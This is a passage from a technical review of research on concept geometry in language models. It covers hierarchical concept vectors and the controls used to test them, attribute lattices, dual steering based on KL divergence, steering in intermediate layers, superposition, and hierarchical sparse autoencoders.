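Lee and colleagues rightly doubt this control in their 2026 survey. If a random parent *r* is nearly perpendicular to the child *v*, then *r*·(*v* − *r*) is close to −‖*r*‖², which is never zero. In the six-token example, replacing the parent of *a* with the mean of *d*, *e* and *f* gives a cosine of −0.5. The invented hierarchy therefore also passes the random-parent control, so passing it is not evidence that a hierarchy is meaningful.

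In another control, Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors but kept the lists. This made "mammal" a meaningless collection, though all its words still belonged to the shuffled "animal". The right angles remained. An appendix to the paper explains why by applying essentially the same calculation as for the six tokens to random vectors. The critics were correct that inclusion is enough to produce a right angle when the child's words are a subset of the parent's and both estimates use all of their words.

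Park and colleagues then estimated every concept from 70% of its words, drawn separately for each concept, so the sample for "mammal" contained words that the sample for "animal" lacked. With shuffled vectors, the right angles disappeared and the cosines fell to around −0.2, but the cosines for the real vectors stayed close to zero.

A rough calculation shows where a figure like −0.2 comes from. It assumes that all word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and it represents each concept by a plain mean. On average, 30% of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample, and these add nothing to the dot product of the two means. The dot product is therefore 0.7 times the parent mean's squared length instead of equal to it, so the step from parent to child points slightly against the parent vector. If the parent has three times as many words as the child, the cosine between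 that step and the parent vector is −0.3/√2.6, or about −0.19.

For real concepts to escape this, the mammals missing from the animal sample must still project onto the animal vector about as far as the animals in it. High dimension, inclusion and whitening can't explain that, because the shuffled vectors share all three. The split-data test is therefore the strongest evidence in the dispute, and it supports Park on hierarchies. The test could be stricter, since the two samples still share most of the child's words. If they shared none, the same calculation would give −0.5 for shuffled concepts, and the value for real ones might also move away from zero.

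Lee and colleagues write that the observation about random concepts weakened Park's claims. This is fair for the binary concepts in the first paper, because random vectors would also be nearly at right angles to each other, as the separable concepts were. But their discussion of the controls does not address the split-data test, which is the best evidence for the hierarchies. The claim about polytopes has the weakest support of the three. Park pointed out in his reply that the theory expects words to concentrate at the corners, but he acknowledged that in practice they are somewhat dispersed.

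### A cause in word statistics

If the hierarchy is real, something in training must produce it. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) propose that the cause is how often words appear near each other. They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often. In Wikipedia, the amount by which two words' co-occurrence exceeds chance falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in the WordNet hierarchy.

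A hierarchy of only "organism", "plant" and "animal" might have a similarity of 1 between a word and itself, 0.3 between words one step apart and 0.1 between words two steps apart. Assigning 0 to "organism", +1 to "plant" and −1 to "animal", then multiplying these numbers by the table of similarities, gives 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for "organism", 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for "plant" and −0.9 for "animal". The result is the original set of numbers multiplied by 0.9, so that set is an eigenvector of the table. Older methods such as word2vec in effect build their word vectors from the leading eigenvectors of such a table, so one axis of the space separates plants from animals. Nava and Wyart prove that in a symmetric tree, broad splits have larger factors than the finer splits below them, so plants separate from animals before birds separate from fish and flowers from trees.

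They tested this on trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. Word2vec-style vectors built from Wikipedia and Gemma-2B's word vectors both matched the predicted axes much better than they did with shuffled labels. The pattern in Gemma appeared with and without whitening, unlike Park's right angles, so this evidence of hierarchy does not depend on the choice of inner product.

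Nava and Wyart also applied Park's right-angle test, with its 70% samples, to vectors built only from their fitted curve of similarity against distance. The cosines were close to zero, as in Gemma, though not exactly zero even without noise. Their only baseline was the random parent, which is easy to beat for the reason Lee and colleagues give. They left out the shuffled vectors that made Park's version of the test informative.

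Park derives the right angles from the requirement that using steering to change "animal" must not change the kind of animal. Nava and Wyart show that ordinary word statistics can produce approximately the same arrangement, so the right angles need not mean that the model has arranged its concepts in order to change them separately. The two accounts are compatible, because Park proves what follows if perfect concept vectors exist, while Nava and Wyart explain why imperfect ones might arise. Extending their proof from word2vec-style vectors to the training of a transformer, the kind of network behind Gemma, is still an open problem.

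### Concepts as bundles of attributes

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that Park specifies a concept by listing its members, because a list of animals doesn't show what they have in common. Xiong instead defines a concept by its attributes, so "bird" might mean whatever can fly, has feathers and lays eggs. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and the vectors beyond the threshold form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap.

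A concept with more attributes has a smaller region, so narrower concepts lie inside broader ones. Any two concepts have a meet, the broadest concept that falls under both, and a join, the narrowest concept that covers both. A structure with these two operations is a lattice. A lattice allows a concept to have several parents, as WordNet does, but Park and colleagues used only one parent per concept when they computed the steps.

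Any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces such a lattice, so the evidence about language models comes mainly from the experiments, not from the theorem that the lattice exists. Xiong had GPT-4o choose attributes and label the objects in five areas of WordNet, then tested whether directions in three models recovered the labels. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 70% and 83%, compared with about 45% to 50% for random directions. Predicting which concepts fall under which others was harder. The best score was 77.1%, for animals in LLaMA-3.1-8B. For plants in Mistral-7B, the method scored 57.1%, below the 60.5% of a simpler method based on averages.

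The meets are also less logical than the theory suggests. The top results for horse and zebra include "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a kind of zebra. The method seems to find words similar to the two inputs more often than words that fall under both. The joins look better. Those for sparrow and robin include "avian" and "songbird".

Xiong's proposal keeps Park's right angles and adds an explanation of why things belong to a category. It also handles names that span several tokens, such as "German shepherd", by averaging the model's internal states over the tokens. Park's estimation method works only for single-token words, so it cannot place Babe Ruth among the baseball players, an example from *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026).

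## Steering with fewer side effects, and what holds beyond the last layer

Park's first two papers evaluate a steering vector by its effect on the log-odds of chosen word pairs. In their 2026 paper, Park and colleagues object that "logit differences are not probabilities". A vector can meet the earlier standard for every chosen pair and still move a lot of probability to words outside the pairs.

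Suppose a model has only three candidates for the word after "He is my": "father" with probability 0.50, "mother" with 0.10 and "friend" with 0.40. We want to make "mother" nine times as likely as "father". Ideally, "friend" would stay at 0.40 while "father" fell to 0.06 and "mother" rose to 0.54. A vector that raises the score of "mother" by 3.8 and that of "friend" by 3, leaving "father" unchanged, achieves the 9:1 ratio but makes "friend" the most likely word. The probabilities become about 0.04 for "father", 0.35 for "mother" and 0.62 for "friend". If the vector instead left the score of "friend" unchanged, the probability of "friend" would fall to 0.07, because raising the score of "mother" increases the total by which softmax divides. The score of "friend" has to rise by 2.1 to keep its probability at 0.40.

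### Distance between predictions

Park and colleagues therefore measure a change by what it does to the whole predicted distribution. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original distribution P and a new distribution Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and large if words that are likely under P are very unlikely under Q. In the example, the off-target question is whether the next word is "friend" or one of the two parents. Ideal steering keeps this split at 0.40 to 0.60, so the divergence is zero. The other vector changes it to 0.62 to 0.38, which gives a divergence of about 0.10.

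Each context vector also has a counterpart among the word vectors. This is the expected word vector, the average of all word vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities:

φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y)

Moving in a straight line between two context vectors has a different effect from doing so between their expected word vectors. Park and colleagues tried both in a model that matches captions to images, with images in place of words. The midpoint between the context vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog" made a picture of a black-and-white dog much more probable than either endpoint did. The midpoint between the expected word vectors instead spread the probability over the pictures that suited either caption.

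A probe belongs with the word vectors, but Euclidean steering adds it to the context vector. Park and his co-authors call this a "type mismatch", the same confusion that Yao and colleagues describe in general terms. Dual steering adds the probe β to the expected word vector instead, and then looks for a context vector that produces the result:

φ(λ_new) = φ(λ) + *t*β

For example, if the word vectors are (0, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0.79, 1) for "friend", then the probe for sex is "mother" minus "father", or (1, 0). Euclidean steering adds 3.8 times this probe to the context vector. That raises the score of "mother" by 3.8 and the score of "friend" by 0.79 × 3.8, or about 3, which is the bad outcome above.

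The expected word vector starts at (0.416, 0.40). Its second entry is the probability of "friend", the only word whose vector has a nonzero second entry. Adding 0.44 times the probe changes only the first entry, so "friend" must stay at 0.40 and 0.44 of the probability must move from "father" to "mother", which is exactly the ideal result.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem assumes we are given a perfect probe β, meaning that the log-odds of the concept equal β·λ plus a constant for every possible context vector λ. Many context vectors give the same reading, such as 90% female. Park and colleagues prove that if one of them has the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction, its expected word vector is the original one plus a multiple of the probe. The slope of the divergence at λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), where φ gives the expected word vector and λ₀ is the starting point.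 At the minimum, this slope must be perpendicular to every direction that keeps the reading fixed, so it must be parallel to β.

A second assumption turns this into a result about side effects. The distribution must factor into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. All pairs then share one ratio: if "mother" is nine times as likely as "father", "sister" must be nine times as likely as "brother". Words outside the pairs must not depend on the concept at all. Under this assumption the divergence splits in two:

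total KL = (initial probability of the pairs) × (KL for the concept) + (off-target KL)

The first term is the same for all context vectors with the same reading, so the vector with the smallest total also has the smallest off-target change. In the example, the first term is 0.60 × 1.49, or 0.89, for both outcomes. The second term is zero for the ideal outcome and 0.10 for the other.

Euclidean steering has a similar property when the probe uses the expected word vector instead of the context vector, but with P and Q exchanged. The first term then contains the probability of the pairs after steering, so moving probability out of the pairs makes that term smaller. Park and his co-authors think this is why Euclidean steering tends to move probability to unrelated words. They acknowledge that real predictions may not factor this way, but the two methods differ either way.

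### The algorithm

No simple formula gives the context vector for a chosen expected word vector, so Park and colleagues approach it in small steps. A small change Δλ changes the expected word vector by about Cov(γ | λ)Δλ, where the covariance weights each word by its current probability. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities and the covariance of the word vectors under them.
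2. Add a small constant α to the diagonal of the covariance matrix.
3. Solve (Cov(γ | λ) + αI)*v* = β for *v*, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Move the context vector a fixed distance along *v*, and repeat from the new position.

The first paper also multiplied a probe by an inverse covariance, but it weighted every word equally and used one matrix for all contexts. Its direction would be the same as dual steering's at a context vector of zero, where every word is equally likely. Real predictions are far more concentrated, and dual steering recalculates the covariance as they change.

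The constant α is needed because an average of word vectors cannot lie outside the region those vectors enclose. In the example, only 0.50 of the probability can move away from "father", so no context vector corresponds to adding more than 0.50 times the probe. If a model assigns almost all its probability to "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains almost no variation between "father" and "mother", and without α the equation in the third part has no solution even at the start of steering.

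Park and his co-authors set α to 0.005. Where the covariance has no variation, the regularised step follows the probe, much as Euclidean steering does. This spreads probability over more words until the concept starts to vary, so the first steps depart from the theorem. The team compared the actual change in the expected word vector with the probe and found that the two were poorly aligned at first, then better aligned, then less so again near the edge of the region.

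The calculation also takes a lot of compute, since Gemma-3-4B's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. Using only the 20,000 most likely tokens at each step caused negligible error, and an iterative solver avoided inverting the matrix.

### Tests on text and images

Park and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with three changes of verb form (to the third person, the "-ing" form and the past tense) and a change from English to French. They used Claude to help build more than 300 word pairs, and took contexts from 10,000 passages of web text. They kept only contexts in which the three most likely next tokens all had the same value of the concept and a combined probability of at least 0.7. The probe was the difference between the two groups' average vectors, computed from either context vectors or expected word vectors.

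The second model was MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. The concepts included blue⇒red for generated pictures of coloured shapes, and dog⇒cat and carrot⇒broccoli for photographs. A picture of a dog with a bicycle forms a pair with a picture of a cat with a bicycle. A picture that contains both a dog and a cat is not in any pair, so steering should not change its probability.

The team tracked three off-target measures as the target concept's probability rose towards 1:

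- the total probability of the word or image pairs, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering
- changes in the ranking of off-target items, weighted by their initial probability

Both methods reached the target, and dual steering generally did better on all three measures. One context ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", where the model gave high probability to verbs such as "maintain" and "operate". Euclidean steering towards the third person gave substantial probability to "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability directly to "maintains" and "operates". When the caption "a photo of one cat" was steered towards "dog", the top result under Euclidean steering was, for part of the way, a picture of a cat and a dog together.

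Dual steering is designed to keep the KL divergence low, so the ranking measure is the more independent check. All the measures concern a single prediction, either the next token or the matching image, so they don't establish that a long passage written under dual steering would be better.

Euclidean steering works well when the total probability of the pairs stays roughly constant. That can happen when the pairs already hold nearly all the probability and the probe favours them over other words. It often happened with probes computed from context vectors, and with these probes Euclidean steering kept the KL divergence low on several concepts. Even then, the ranking of off-target words could shift considerably.

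A poor probe hurts both methods. Contexts steered by the dual method usually showed the concept less strongly than natural contexts with the same probe reading, so the assumption of a perfect probe failed in practice. Dual steering still had the smaller side effects, but it cannot correct a probe that mixes French with maleness, because it makes the least disruptive change that produces a given probe reading.

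Park and colleagues compared dual steering only with Euclidean steering, so their experiments don't test whether it narrows the gap they acknowledge between linear methods and fine-tuning.

### Steering in earlier layers

All of these theorems concern the context vector that softmax reads directly. Most steering takes place in intermediate layers, and later layers transform the altered state before softmax reads it. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory is about the last layer, but experiments keep finding that probes and steering work best in the middle layers. Nobody has explained why. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, of traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy, probes and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28.

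Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, carry the geometry of softmax back to these layers. They use the Jacobian J, a table of how much each entry of the final context vector changes when each entry of the intermediate state changes slightly. If H is the probability-weighted covariance from dual steering, a small change δ in the intermediate state has a cost of about

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ(JᵀHJ)δ

The best direction is then the inverse of JᵀHJ (with a regularising constant) times Jᵀβ. At the last layer J is the identity matrix, so the formula reduces to Park's step. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses the same regularised construction.

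Wang and colleagues tested three verb forms in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The fairest comparison is with a version of their method that treats the space as Euclidean. For the same change in the concept, the correction reduced off-target KL by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama and 2.5 in Qwen. The results for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. The method did better than the Euclidean version in 70 to 87% of cases. In the larger models, each case took a few hundred partial runs of the network.

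Their off-target measure is also narrower than Park's. It covers only words outside the pairs and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. In the example with "father", "mother" and "friend", only "friend" is outside the pair, so its rescaled probability is always 1 and the measure would be zero however much its actual probability changed. The reported gains therefore don't show whether the method prevents the leak that Park and his co-authors found.

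A single steering vector may also be unsuitable in these layers. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each context, they computed the direction that most increased the probability of words associated with a concept. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts were nearly perpendicular. Even in late layers, a direction taken from another context had at most 40% of the alignment of the one computed for the context itself.

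This is a stronger objection to a fixed steering vector than to a fixed probe. Even with a fixed probe, dual steering takes a different step in each context, because the covariance depends on the prediction. In intermediate layers, the Jacobian also varies with context.

Shafran and Geva also found that the output is sensitive to only a few dozen directions in the intermediate state, about 1% of the dimensions. Ordinary probes often lie largely outside these directions. Restricting probes to them improved the median steering score by 17% (Llama) to 118% (Gemma), while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. However, the restricted probes often did no better than the plain difference between average states, so the gain comes mostly from fixing a weakness of ordinary probes.

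### More concepts than dimensions

Superposition poses a different problem for Park's first two papers, which require causally separable concepts to be at exact right angles after whitening. This limits LLaMA-2 to 4,096 such concepts. *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains that the number of directions can grow exponentially with the dimension if the angles only have to be close to right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* concludes that a model can store exponentially many features that linear probes can still read.

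If a model represents more than *d* concepts that are all separable from one another, Park's conditions cannot hold exactly for all of them. For instance, three concepts in a plane might have directions 120 degrees apart, so steering that raises one reading by 1 lowers each of the others by 0.5. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be closer to 0.02, so each side effect is small, though many could add up.

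The theory can therefore still hold approximately under superposition. The LLaMA-2 experiments cannot establish whether it holds exactly, because 27 concepts in 4,096 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular either way. Dual steering avoids this problem because its theorem does not depend on the angles between concepts.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are designed for superposition, and *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, by Muchane, Richardson, Park and Veitch, adapts one to Park's account of hierarchies. Each high-level feature, such as "dog", has its own small autoencoder that works in a space of 4 or 8 dimensions. It runs only if "dog" is active, and it selects one subfeature, such as "corgi". The network then adds the two vectors, as Park does when he represents a corgi as "dog" plus the vector from "dog" to "corgi".

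Muchane and his co-authors trained their autoencoder on a billion internal states from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, recorded as the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the states better than a standard autoencoder with the same number of high-level features. With 64 subfeatures per feature, it matched a standard autoencoder that needed four times as much computation.

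The features were also somewhat more consistent across languages. The team compared the eight strongest features for an English sentence and its French translation, counting those that appeared in only one of the two sets. This count can range from 0 to 16, and its average fell from 9.8 to 8.4. Some features remained hard to interpret, and reconstruction was still far from perfect.

These results support hierarchy as a design principle but provide little evidence for the right angles in Park's theory. The team added a penalty, based on the first paper, that pushes the vector for detecting one feature to be perpendicular to the vector for writing another. In tests on word vectors, removing the penalty made no obvious difference to the hierarchy or to how interpretable the features were. The team kept it mainly because it reduced the number of features that never became active. They did not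 test whether steering one feature left the others alone.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this for other sparse autoencoders. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and applied the autoencoders to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The features looked well separated when judged by correlation. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features.

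The results for steering were different. Mueller and colleagues strengthened the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as past tense or positive sentiment, and measured the effects with probes on the last layer. Their score was the intended effect divided by the sum of the effects on values of the other concepts, so a score of 1 means that the side effects together are as large as the intended effect. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and how strongly concepts were correlated in the training data. The best individual features scored up to 1.29.

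Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, so the features did not interfere with one another in the usual sense. Additive effects are expected if features behave as vectors, but those vectors can still overlap with the probes for other concepts. Independent control also requires the steering vector for each concept to have a zero inner product with the probe for every other concept, which is the second of Park's conditions from 2023.

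The experiment covered only four concepts, in artificial sentences and two small models. Mueller and colleagues also chose features by how well they detect a concept, which may not be the best way to choose features for steering. They did not try dual steering or its extension to intermediate layers, so it is still unknown whether either would make these features more selective.
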